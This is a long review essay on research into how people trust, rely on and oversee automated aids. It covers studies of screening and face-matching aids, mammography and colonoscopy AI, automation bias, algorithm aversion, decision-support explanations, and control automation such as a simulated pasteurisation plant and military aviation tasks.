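A person working with an aid should ideally do better than either would alone. Wiczorek and Meyer tested whether people manage this in a simulated factory task. 80 students sorted products into good and faulty by the length of bars on a screen. They first worked alone and had an average d′ of 1.8. Then half of them got an aid that was better than they were (d′ of 2.6, with 90% of its judgements correct), and the other half got one that was worse (d′ of 1.05, with 70% correct).

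Without feedback on their decisions, students with the better aid reached a d′ of only 2.0, which was not reliably better than working alone. They would have scored 2.6 if they had followed every recommendation. Students with the worse aid should have ignored it, but they partly followed it and scored 1.6, which was lower than they scored unaided.

Only half of these results fit the popular explanation that people use an aid when they trust it more than themselves. Students rated their trust in the better aid about as high as their confidence in themselves (3.35 and 3.48 out of 5), although it was much more accurate than they were. Those with the worse aid trusted it clearly less than themselves but used it anyway. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, giving some weight to its advice out of something like courtesy and keeping some decisions for themselves because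 they feel they ought to contribute.

Telling students after each decision whether they had been right helped those with the better aid, who rose to 2.5, but not those with the worse one. Feedback also made students follow both aids more, though it didn't raise their trust ratings.

Face matching gives a similar result with an aid closer to real use. Border officers compare a traveller's face with a passport photograph, and people are surprisingly bad at this when they do not know the face. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, recruited 160 people online and showed each one 80 pairs of faces. Participants judged the first 40 pairs alone. For the other 40, they also saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and were told, truthfully, that it was right 95% of the time. Accuracy rose from 82% to 91%, but participants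 would have scored 95% if they had always copied the system.

Participants seem to have expected this. Before the aided part they predicted an average score of 81.5%, even though they knew how accurate the system was. Those who said beforehand that they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for those who did not. But people who trusted the system were also misled more by its wrong verdicts, which it gave on two of the 40 pairs. When people judged such pairs without seeing a verdict, they got about 1.6 out of 2 right whether or not they trusted the system. When they saw the wrong verdict, those who trusted the system got 1.06 right and those who did not got 1.33.

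In that experiment, more trust was better overall because the system was right on 38 of 40 pairs. But a border officer's job is to catch the two errors. Carragher and colleagues point out that a person who accepts every answer the system gives improves their own score but adds nothing to the system's accuracy. Still, fifteen participants got every aided pair right. People who matched or beat the system tended to be good at the task already, and people who trusted the system more also scored higher with its help.

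The system had the same hit and false-alarm rates as the airport software described earlier, 95% and 5%. Its verdicts were believable because half of the pairs showed two different people. At a passport desk where one traveller in a hundred was an impostor, only 16% of its "different person" verdicts would be right, so an officer would have much more reason to overrule them.

Zhou's study of baggage screening seems to show people outperforming their aids. Eighteen graduate students at Tsinghua University searched X-ray images with a simulated aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. With a simple alarm, their d′ exceeded the aid's by about 70%, 41% and 11% respectively. But there were only six students at each level, and Zhou excluded one further participant because his accuracy fell below the aid's. The other experiments found this same failure, so excluding him makes the result look better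 than it was. In interviews, students with the 70% aid said they felt they had to check every image the aid had marked safe, while those with the 90% aid were willing to follow it.

Telling users about an aid's errors in advance might help. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people at a Canadian university look for mines in sonar images of the seabed. An automated aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Its overall accuracy was always 83%, but it gave false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine in one block of trials and on 24% in another, where it missed fewer mines. The researchers told half of the participants which setting was in use and what false-alarm rate to expect.

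The informed participants trusted the aid more, and their trust did not fall when false alarms doubled. Their own willingness to report a mine stayed about the same, whereas uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid did. Knowing the rate seems to have helped people keep their own standard, but it did not help them find mines. After practice, participants were right on 81% to 82% of images with the aid and on 84% without it, so the information increased trust in an aid that did not make these participants more accurate. Knocton and colleagues see the higher trust as consistent with earlier research in which information made trust more appropriate, but it is hard to tell from their experiment whether trust was better founded or only higher.

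### Why errors on easy cases cost the most trust

People rarely know how often an aid is right, so they judge it by the errors they notice. A security officer who sees the software miss a large pair of scissors in plain view will remember it. If the software misses a ceramic blade hidden behind a laptop, the officer will probably miss it too and trust the software as much as before.

In a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues, cited by Carragher and colleagues, people searched for targets with the help of an aid that made mistakes either only on hard images or on some easy ones as well. Those who saw it fail on easy images trusted it less and performed worse overall. They also disagreed with it more on the hard images, where they most needed help. It made little difference whether the errors on easy images were misses or false alarms.

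This loss of trust is reasonable when the aid is a person, since a colleague who can't spot scissors won't spot a hidden blade. The same reasoning is less reliable for software, which may fail at tasks that people find easy. An image program can miss an obvious object lying at an unusual angle and still detect faint outlines better than any officer. Users who judge software as they would a colleague will reject its good advice on hard cases because it made mistakes on easy ones.

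This may also help explain why false alarms did so much damage in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. In practice, false alarms are often easy errors, because an alarm shows people where to look and they can see at once that nothing is wrong. People may never discover a miss, or may discover it too late to connect it with the aid.

Errors on hard cases carry a different risk because they are difficult to catch and don't reduce trust. Carragher and colleagues placed their system's extra errors on the pairs of faces that were closest to the borderline for a real algorithm. Participants' trust in the system rose slightly over the session, from 7.5 to 7.8 out of 10, even though they saw it make mistakes and accepted many of them. Earlier work by the same group found that people and algorithms tend to fail on the same pairs. Where that holds, users are least able to catch the aid's errors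 on the pairs where it is most likely to make them.

### Clinicians who read images with AI

Medical imaging now provides evidence from professionals doing real work. It resembles the airport example because disease is rare. In breast screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women in the German screening programme, where radiologists could choose whether to use AI software. If a radiologist marked an examination as normal but the software classified it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again and marked the suspicious area. The alert appeared for 3,959 examinations. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them (27%), and 204 of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. Rejecting nearly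 three alerts in four may well have been good judgement rather than the cry-wolf effect, since only about 5% of alerts led to a diagnosis, but nobody knows how many cancers were among the rejected alerts. Overall, radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not, without calling back a higher proportion of women for further tests.

Alerts test compliance, while the Swedish MASAI trial, which published its final results in 2026, comes closer to testing reliance. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI. When the software rated an examination as low risk, one radiologist read it instead of the usual two. If the low ratings had made radiologists careless, more cancers should have surfaced in the months after a clear screening result. There were slightly fewer, 1.55 per thousand women with AI and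 1.76 without it. The trial didn't measure trust, but its result is reassuring about how these radiologists responded to low-risk ratings.

Radiologists can still be misled when the software is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms for signs of cancer with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, some of which the researchers had made wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. Wrong suggestions were more common in this experiment than they would be with a good commercial system, and no patient's health was at stake, so the figures don't show how often radiologists are misled in a clinic.

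### Losing skill and trusting too much

A clinician who regularly works with an aid may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software draws a box on the video around anything that looks like one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The centres still carried out some colonoscopies without it, so the study could compare unaided work before and after the introduction.

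In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without the software. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain the fall.

The study was observational, and there are other possible explanations. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. After the software was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the rate they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If lost skill were the whole explanation, the software should have made up for more of it. A change in workload or in the patients might have lowered detection rates both with and without the software. The results justify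 concern about lost skill, but a randomised study would be needed to establish it.

Even if the doctors did lose skill, this would be a different problem from excess trust. Excess trust causes errors while the aid is present, when a user accepts a wrong output that they could have corrected, whereas lost skill shows most clearly when the aid is absent. The doctors in the Polish study missed adenomas when the software was not drawing any boxes, so they cannot have been deferring to it then.

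In the face-matching experiment, by contrast, participants did worse on the difficult pairs when they saw a wrong verdict from the system than when they saw none. The session took about 16 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to compare faces. They still had the skill, but the system's verdict stopped them from using it fully.

Excess trust and loss of skill can lead to each other. A doctor who trusts the software too much may search the bowel wall less carefully, and so get less practice. A doctor with less skill has more reason to depend on the software and is less able to notice its mistakes. But skill can decline even when trust is well calibrated. If the software finds most adenomas, a doctor can reasonably leave more of the searching to it, and after some months may search less well without it. Telling that doctor the software's exact error rate would correct any excess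 trust, but it would not replace the lost practice.

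## Cognitive aids: forecasts and recommendations

A security officer who doubts an alarm can open the suitcase and look, but someone who doubts a forecast or a recommendation often has no direct way to check it. Even the outcome may not show whether the advice was right. Suppose hospital software recommends one of two drugs, the doctor prescribes it, and the patient recovers in a week. The other drug might have worked in three days, or the patient might have recovered without either. If the patient gets worse instead, the advice may still have been right, because even the better drug fails some people.

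Forecasts are hard to judge for a similar reason. A 70% chance of rain is consistent with both a wet day and a dry day, so a farmer can test the forecaster only by recording many such forecasts and counting how often it rained.

Users of cognitive aids also tend to see less of the evidence than users of perceptual aids. When an aid marks a shape on an X-ray image, the officer can examine that shape. A doctor may see only the name of a recommended drug, although the recommendation may be calculated from the data of thousands of earlier patients.

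Trust in a cognitive aid depends heavily on whether the advice seems plausible and agrees with the user's own view. In the first experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results*, students steering a simulated ship had learned a navigation rule that usually favours turning right. They followed 82% of the aid's correct recommendations to turn right, but only 61% of those to turn left. Users can do better by checking the advice, but checking takes time.

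### When checking is worth the time

Suppose a machine in a factory has stopped and software recommends replacing a pump. The software's recommendations are wrong 5% of the time, and each wrong one keeps the machine idle for another 200 minutes. The technician can test the pump first, and the test catches 80% of the errors. On average, testing saves

0.05 × 0.80 × 200 = 8 minutes

so it pays only if it takes less than 8 minutes. A technician who skips a ten-minute test saves two minutes per repair on average. Over 100 repairs, that technician will also replace the wrong part about five times, and an observer who saw only those five would probably conclude that the technician trusted the software too much.

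If the software improves and is wrong only 1% of the time, testing saves 1.6 minutes on average, so even a five-minute test, which was worthwhile before, wastes time. Skipping the test saves the factory time, but one error in 100 repairs still gets through, as it did with the old software and the test.

Technicians can do better by testing only the recommendations that surprise them. Suppose an experienced technician finds 20 of every 100 recommendations odd, including four of the five wrong ones. Before subtracting the time it takes, a test then saves 32 minutes on average for an odd recommendation and 2 minutes for any other. If each test takes ten minutes, testing all 100 recommendations loses 200 minutes overall, while testing only the odd ones saves 440. Technicians can therefore sensibly decide what to check by comparing the advice with their own view. This fails when the software and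 the technician make the same mistake, because the recommendation doesn't seem odd.

This arithmetic also requires the technician to know how often the software is wrong. If errors surface late or never, checking may be the only way to learn the error rate, and someone who has stopped checking can't tell whether it is 5% or 1%. The lost time may also affect different people, since the technician spends ten minutes on the test but the factory bears the 200-minute delay.

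### Automation bias

The best-known demonstration of automation bias is an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and what to press. The experimenters told them that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right.

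Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges or map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

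These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. Commission errors were more common among students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges (a correlation of .66). The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

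The effort of checking does not explain these errors well, because a glance at the gauge would have been enough. But the joystick task needed constant attention, and a wrong button press harmed nobody. The aid also barely counted as cognitive, because each event had one fixed response, as with the ground-proximity alarm.

Professional pilots made a similar error in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco on which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Afterwards they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. A prediction based on the pilots' stated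 rule for using the display would have been badly wrong.

Automation bias is also hard to remove. In another experiment that Skitka reports, 144 students did the same kind of task alone or in pairs, and followed an average of 3.25 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, and telling students beforehand that they must verify all made no difference. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

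Experiments with diagnostic aids come closer to the factory example. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two studies from 2008 in which people supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an aid named the fault and suggested what to do. At one point it named the wrong fault, and 21% of participants in one study and 75% in the other followed it. Most of those who followed it had not checked every reading needed to verify the diagnosis.

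In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues examined how such errors happen. Eighty-eight engineering students used the same simulation with an aid that diagnosed a fault, planned the repair and carried it out once they approved. Until they approved, it was a cognitive aid. Students could check a diagnosis by clicking on readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds, and most faults took only two to four readings to check. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected it, and the experimenters asked what the student had checked and seen.

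Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and they had reached that error in three different ways:

- Six had not checked all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened every necessary reading but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower.
- One had seen and remembered the contradictory readings but followed the aid anyway, and could not clearly say why.

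The four students who apparently checked the readings without taking them in matter most for anyone who oversees an aid, because a computer log would show that they had made every required check. Only their answers to questions afterwards showed that the checks had not helped. They may instead have read the figures correctly and then misremembered them to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall every reading. This does not rule out misremembering, because a reading that exposes an error is easier to remember. Eleven errors are also too few to show how common each route to error is.

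Students were much less likely to accept the wrong diagnosis if they had seen the aid fail once at the start of the session. Two of those 44 students accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen a failure. The number of correct diagnoses before the final error, five or 20, had no clear effect.

### People who reject algorithms and people who prefer them

Research on statistical forecasts found what looks like the opposite problem. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave people a choice between a human forecaster and an algorithm. People often chose the human, although algorithms of this kind forecast more accurately. They avoided the algorithm most after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it do better than the human. When both made the same mistake, people lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human.

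Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, challenged the idea that people generally prefer human judgement. In six experiments, they told lay people that a piece of advice came either from an algorithm or from a person, and measured how far each participant moved towards it. The usual formula for this "weight of advice" is:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

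For example, someone who first guesses 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 110 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. Participants gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm, even though they could not see how it worked, but they still gave too little weight to advice in general. People can therefore prefer algorithms to other people and still depend on algorithms too little. The students in Wiczorek and Meyer's factory task depended too little on their aid when it outperformed them.

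These results conflict less than they seem to, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against an algorithm after seeing its mistakes, while most of the people who made commission errors in the life-support simulation had not noticed that the aid was wrong. The same person can accept wrong advice for months and then lose confidence in the aid after the first error they notice.

People's use of an aid also depends on how they can act on their doubts. A person choosing between two forecasters can express doubt about one only by picking the other. The engineering students who had seen their aid fail could keep using it and check it more carefully, which they did. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Much of what looks like distrust of algorithms may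 therefore be reluctance to give up the final say.

People may avoid both aversion and automation bias when they can see at once how good each piece of advice was. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) had more than 400 people play an online game in which they drilled for oil on a map. An AI system recommended where to drill next, and the map showed how much oil a spot held as soon as the player chose it. The researchers measured dependence by how close players drilled to the recommended spot. Players depended more on accurate systems than on inaccurate ones, and showed neither aversion nor automation bias. Their questionnaire answers about the system tracked its accuracy less closely than their drilling did. Professionals might behave differently, because the players had no money or safety at stake and no expertise to defend.

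Advice from another person can also compete with a machine's. In 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane were flying towards each other, and their collision-avoidance systems told one crew to descend and the other to climb. The second crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. *In Automation We Trust?*, by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, cites this accident as the reason for a 2016 experiment on conflicting advice, in which 126 students were asked to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy. A computerised map favoured one route, and an intelligence officer on video recommended another.

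Students who saw the task as riskier trusted the officer more, but their trust in the map did not change. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. Pearson and colleagues suggest that judging whether the map deserved trust may have been too much extra work. If so, the effort of checking an aid could lead some people to reject it and others to accept it blindly. But the evidence for this is thin. The researchers did not vary the workload, the workload questionnaire was unreliable in this experiment, and students who distrusted the map for some other reason may have found the task harder.

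### How trust changes after each recommendation

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured people's trust after every recommendation. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures and then, in 40 trials, picked which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial they chose an answer, saw which picture an aid recommended, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

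| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

(People almost never abandoned a right answer that the aid supported, or a wrong one that it also supported, so the table leaves out those two cases.)

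A wrong recommendation lowered trust about three times as much as a right one raised it. If these averages held throughout, an aid would have to be right about 75% of the time to keep trust from falling. The final trust ratings fit this calculation, averaging 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

The size of each change also depended on things other than the quality of the advice. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when people had first been wrong and by 1.2 when they already knew the answer, which is understandable because advice is more useful to someone who needs it. Wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 points when people kept their right answer and by 5.0 when the aid misled them. This difference is harder to justify, because the aid had made the same kind of error in both cases. A doctor who overrules bad advice in time has learned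 as much about the software as one who follows it and harms a patient, but may become less wary of it.

These figures come from a task in which people learned the truth within seconds. When errors stay hidden, plausible but wrong advice may leave trust unchanged or even raise it, as may have happened in Carragher and colleagues' face-matching experiment.

Manzey and colleagues followed trust over a longer session and compared it with how carefully students checked the aid's diagnoses. Among students who worked with the aid through 20 correct diagnoses, one failure at the start lowered trust sharply. Trust took most of those 20 diagnoses to recover and never reached the level of students who had seen no failure. Students who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. They kept this up even as their trust returned, so a trust questionnaire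 late in the session would have missed most of the failure's effect.

Dependence can also change less than trust. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of trust in AI where decisions involved risk or conflicting information. Only one, a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next. Participants' trust ratings fell modestly, and their dependence on the advice fell even less. Patton and Wickens found a similar pattern, so a drop in trust after an error does not prove that people have become more careful.

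### Whether explaining the advice helps

If people misjudge advice because they can't see what it is based on, showing them should help. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tests two ways of doing this in the ship simulation, both with psychology students working online. As a second ship approached, an aid recommended turning left or right, and the students had eight seconds to choose a manoeuvre. They knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

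In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took account of safety, efficiency and the navigation rule that favours turning right. They followed 61% of its correct recommendations to break the rule by turning left. In a 2020 study with an earlier version of the aid, students followed 48%. The paper attributes the increase to the explanation, because students who know that the aid has taken the rule into account can assume there is a reason to break it.

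That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The 2020 aid did not use the navigation rule, so the newer students had both a different aid and a different explanation. They were also a separate group, tested at another time. A proper test would give everyone the same aid and explain it to only half of them. The paper also first reports that the newer students steered more safely than the earlier ones, then later reports no improvement.

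The second experiment did assign students at random. All 56 used the same aid, but half also saw its confidence in each recommendation. The confidence display had no detectable effect on trust, safety or how often students followed the advice (75% with it and 72% without). It did not help them spot errors either. Students followed 61% of the wrong recommendations with the display and 51% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

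The weakness may lie in the numbers on the display, since they hardly changed with the quality of the advice:

| Difficulty of the problem | Recommendations that were right | Confidence shown | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 75–80% | 81% |
| Medium | 73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard | 59% | 65–69% | 64% |

A student who saw 78% had no way to know that such recommendations were always right, and one who saw 66% had little reason to expect errors 40% of the time. A display that matched the aid's real accuracy might have worked better, so the experiment is weak evidence against confidence displays in general.

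Students also followed the aid less on hard problems, where the researchers had expected them to depend on it more. The paper attributes this to students noticing the aid's errors on these problems and losing trust in it. A simpler explanation is that students and the aid were more likely to disagree when the right turn was hard to see. On easy problems, most students would have made the recommended turn anyway. The experiment can't distinguish this agreement from dependence, because nobody chose a turn before seeing the recommendation.

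Students who trusted the aid more also followed it more. The correlation was .45 in the first experiment, and .59 and .67 in the two halves of the second, far above the average of .15 that Patton found across earlier work. One reason for the stronger correlation may be that people must deliberately accept or reject a recommendation, which is when Chancey and colleagues expect trust to affect behaviour. But students rated their trust only at the end, so those who had followed the aid may have inferred from this that they trusted it.

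Conversational AI assistants can also hide the basis for their answers. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) asked 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries to solve three increasingly complex problems about a simulated factory. Half used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the others used a dashboard of charts and filters with the same data. Dashboard users must find the relevant figures and draw the conclusion themselves. A chatbot can do both for its users, but they then see less of the data behind its answer.

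The chatbot made the work feel easier, though less so as the problems became more complex. Managers using it finished the simplest problem in 81 seconds on average, compared with 118 for those using the dashboard, but it saved no time on the two more complex problems. Overall accuracy was similar, averaging 76% with the chatbot and 73% with the dashboard. On the most complex problem, both groups scored only about half the available points.

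After each problem, the managers said how willing they would be to act on what they had learned. There was no clear difference between the chatbot and dashboard groups if they had to act on that tool alone, or if they could get a colleague's second opinion. But the chatbot group was more willing to act if they could first verify the information with another analytical tool. This result needs repeating, because only one of the three questions showed a difference and the answers concern what managers said they would do. If it holds up, it suggests that these managers valued the chatbot as a quick way to get an answer that they would then check elsewhere. Checking would reduce the 37 seconds the chatbot saved them on the simplest problem.

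## Control aids: automation that acts in a person's place

A control aid such as an autopilot keeps acting until someone stops it. Its user therefore chooses whether to hand over a task and, from then on, whether and when to take it back. With an aid that only makes recommendations, the user must instead accept each one before it has any effect.

A pilot hands control to the autopilot by pressing a button, usually at a quiet moment and with a clear idea of what the aircraft is doing. Leaving the autopilot on requires no action, so the pilot may go an hour without thinking about it. Chancey and colleagues argue that trust affects behaviour mainly when people face an obvious choice. If so, trust should influence whether people hand over a task more than how well they watch it afterwards.

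Taking a task back from automation is harder than rejecting its advice. A driver who doubts the car's steering has to notice the problem, work out where the car is heading and steer. At 110 kilometres per hour, a driver who needs six seconds to do this will travel about 180 metres before regaining control. Waiting too long is dangerous, but so is grabbing the wheel when the car was steering well.

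### The pasteurisation plant

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied these choices in a simulated dairy plant that pasteurised raw milk, heating it enough to kill harmful bacteria. The plant had two pumps and a heater, and participants could put each under automatic or manual control. The settings depended on one another, since milk pumped through the heater too fast would not get hot enough. In the 1992 experiment, as Yang and colleagues describe it, participants ran the plant 60 times over three days, including ten practice runs, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each run. On runs 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

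Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after the faults. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis on four experiments with the plant, found that the effects of both temporary and continuous faults spread over several runs. Lee and Moray modelled this by predicting trust from its previous value, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In simplified form:

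trust now = a × previous trust + b × output − c × fault

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much trust carries over from one run to the next. Suppose a is 0.7 and a fault lowers trust by 3 points. If the pump works normally from then on, trust is still 2.1 points below its usual level after one run, 1.5 after two and 0.7 after four. With a smaller a, operators would regain their trust sooner after a fault.

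In their review of this work, Lee and See report that trust recovers after a one-off fault, but that a lasting fault lowers trust until operators understand it and learn to work around it. Trust can then rise again even though the pump still has the fault. This is reasonable, because an operator who knows that a pump always delivers a tenth too little can allow for it.

Trust did not fully recover when the automation became reliable again, and Lee and See suggest a reason that applies particularly to control aids. A security officer who ignores baggage software still sees what it marks and may notice that it has improved. An operator who runs a pump by hand cannot see how the automatic controller would have run it. Two operators whose initial trust differs only slightly can therefore end up with very different levels of trust. One switches the controller on, sees it work and trusts it more,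 while the other leaves it off and never gets a reason to reconsider.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

A drop in trust is not enough to predict when an operator will take over. Someone who distrusts the pump controller but cannot run the pump manually should probably leave it on. Lee and Moray therefore asked operators to rate their trust in the automation and their confidence in their manual control. In their 1994 work, operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it did not.

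Suppose one operator rates their trust at 6 and their self-confidence at 4, and another rates theirs at 8 and 9. By this rule the first uses the automation and the second does not, although the second trusts it more. Comparing trust ratings between people can therefore mislead about who will use a control aid. Among the 18 operators in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, those who trusted the automation more used it slightly less, if anything (correlations of −.23, −.18 and −.17, collected by Patton). Correlations that small could easily arise by chance among 18 people, but they do not support the idea that trust alone decides use.

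Lee's thesis seems to point the other way. A statistical model based on trust and self-confidence accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. But the model followed operators over time, so it could detect that a person switched to manual control as their trust fell, even if they had always trusted the automation more than other operators did. It also included each operator's standing bias towards automatic or manual control, and models of this type use earlier values in the series. The percentages therefore do not measure the contribution of trust alone. Lee repeated the result in another experiment with different faults, which makes it more convincing.

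Patton's own experiments, completed in 2023, support the idea that the comparison between trust and self-confidence also affects the use of automation in other tasks. In a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when they trusted it more relative to themselves. Making the work harder did not change how much they used it, as Lee and Moray's rule would predict, because the harder work did not lower their self-confidence either. In a later task, people looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third experiment, use depended on how demanding people felt the work was, as well as on changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence. Workload may therefore lead people to hand over a task for reasons that the rule leaves out.

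The rule describes what people do, which may not be what they should do. Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, researchers built automation from participants' own behaviour, so it performed exactly as well as they did. Participants still had more confidence in themselves. A person with that bias will neglect a good control aid even if they judge the aid correctly, so better information about the aid would not help.

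People also seem to have different reasons for delegating tasks to machines than to colleagues. In an experiment published in 2000, which Lee and See also describe, operators of a pasteurisation plant could delegate control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same program ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more closely related to delegation when operators thought they were dealing with a machine. This may be because they felt fully responsible for what the machine did but felt they shared responsibility with a colleague.

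### What military aviators chose to hand over

Ranes and colleagues tested these ideas on 17 US Army aviators, who use automation at work and had flown almost 2,200 hours on average. In a computer simulation, the aviators had to track a target, manage resources, handle communications and monitor the state of the system, all at the same time. They could hand any of these four jobs to the automation whenever they wanted, and the computer prompted them to do so if their performance on a job fell too low. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

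The aviators' choices depended strongly on the task. Without any prompt, they handed over resource management in 59 of the 68 trials (87%) and tracking in 51 (75%), but communications in only 25 (37%) and system monitoring in 24 (35%). Tracking and resource management need constant adjustment, so handing them over frees both hands and attention. Radio calls need answering only now and then, and an aviator may find answering one as easy as setting up the automation.

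By contrast, aviators were about equally likely to accept a prompt to hand over for every job, but they accepted prompts more often when they were busy. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. They kept the automation running longer when they handed over without being prompted.

The aviators' trust ratings had no detectable link to what they handed over, whether they followed prompts or how long they left the automation on. Neither did their general inclination to trust technology, although those more inclined to trust it rated the automation higher after each trial. With 17 people, a correlation has to reach nearly .5 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a modest link. The aviators also rated the automation as a whole but chose job by job what to hand over, and a single rating cannot explain why someone hands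 over the tracking and keeps the radio. Ranes and colleagues did not report asking the aviators how confident they were in their own skill at each job, which is the other half of Lee and Moray's rule.

The aviators also did not use the 90% automation more than the 70% automation, perhaps because they had only five minutes to notice the difference. Each additional 10% of the time with automation on was associated with about one more point on the task score. However, their workload ratings did not fall. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept watching the automation even when it was working reliably. They may also have turned to it at the busiest moments, when they would have felt even more stretched without it.

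### How smooth operation weakens oversight

An operator who hands over a task and sees nothing go wrong has less and less reason to check it. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. Checking less often delays the discovery of any fault. If an operator glances at an autopilot every ten minutes instead of every two, the average time to notice a fault rises from one minute to five.

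Trust only partly explains how often people check an automated task. In *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments and found that people looked at the task less often when they rated the automation's performance more highly. Their beliefs about how the automation worked and what it was for were not linked to how often they looked.

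The link between trust and monitoring is probably weak. Patton found an average correlation of −.31 in two small experiments, which would mean that trust accounted for about 10% of the differences in how much people monitored the automation. The average falls to −.14 if it includes an experiment in which people had to ask for extra information before they accepted or rejected the automation's suggestion, because people who trusted the automation more checked more in that experiment.

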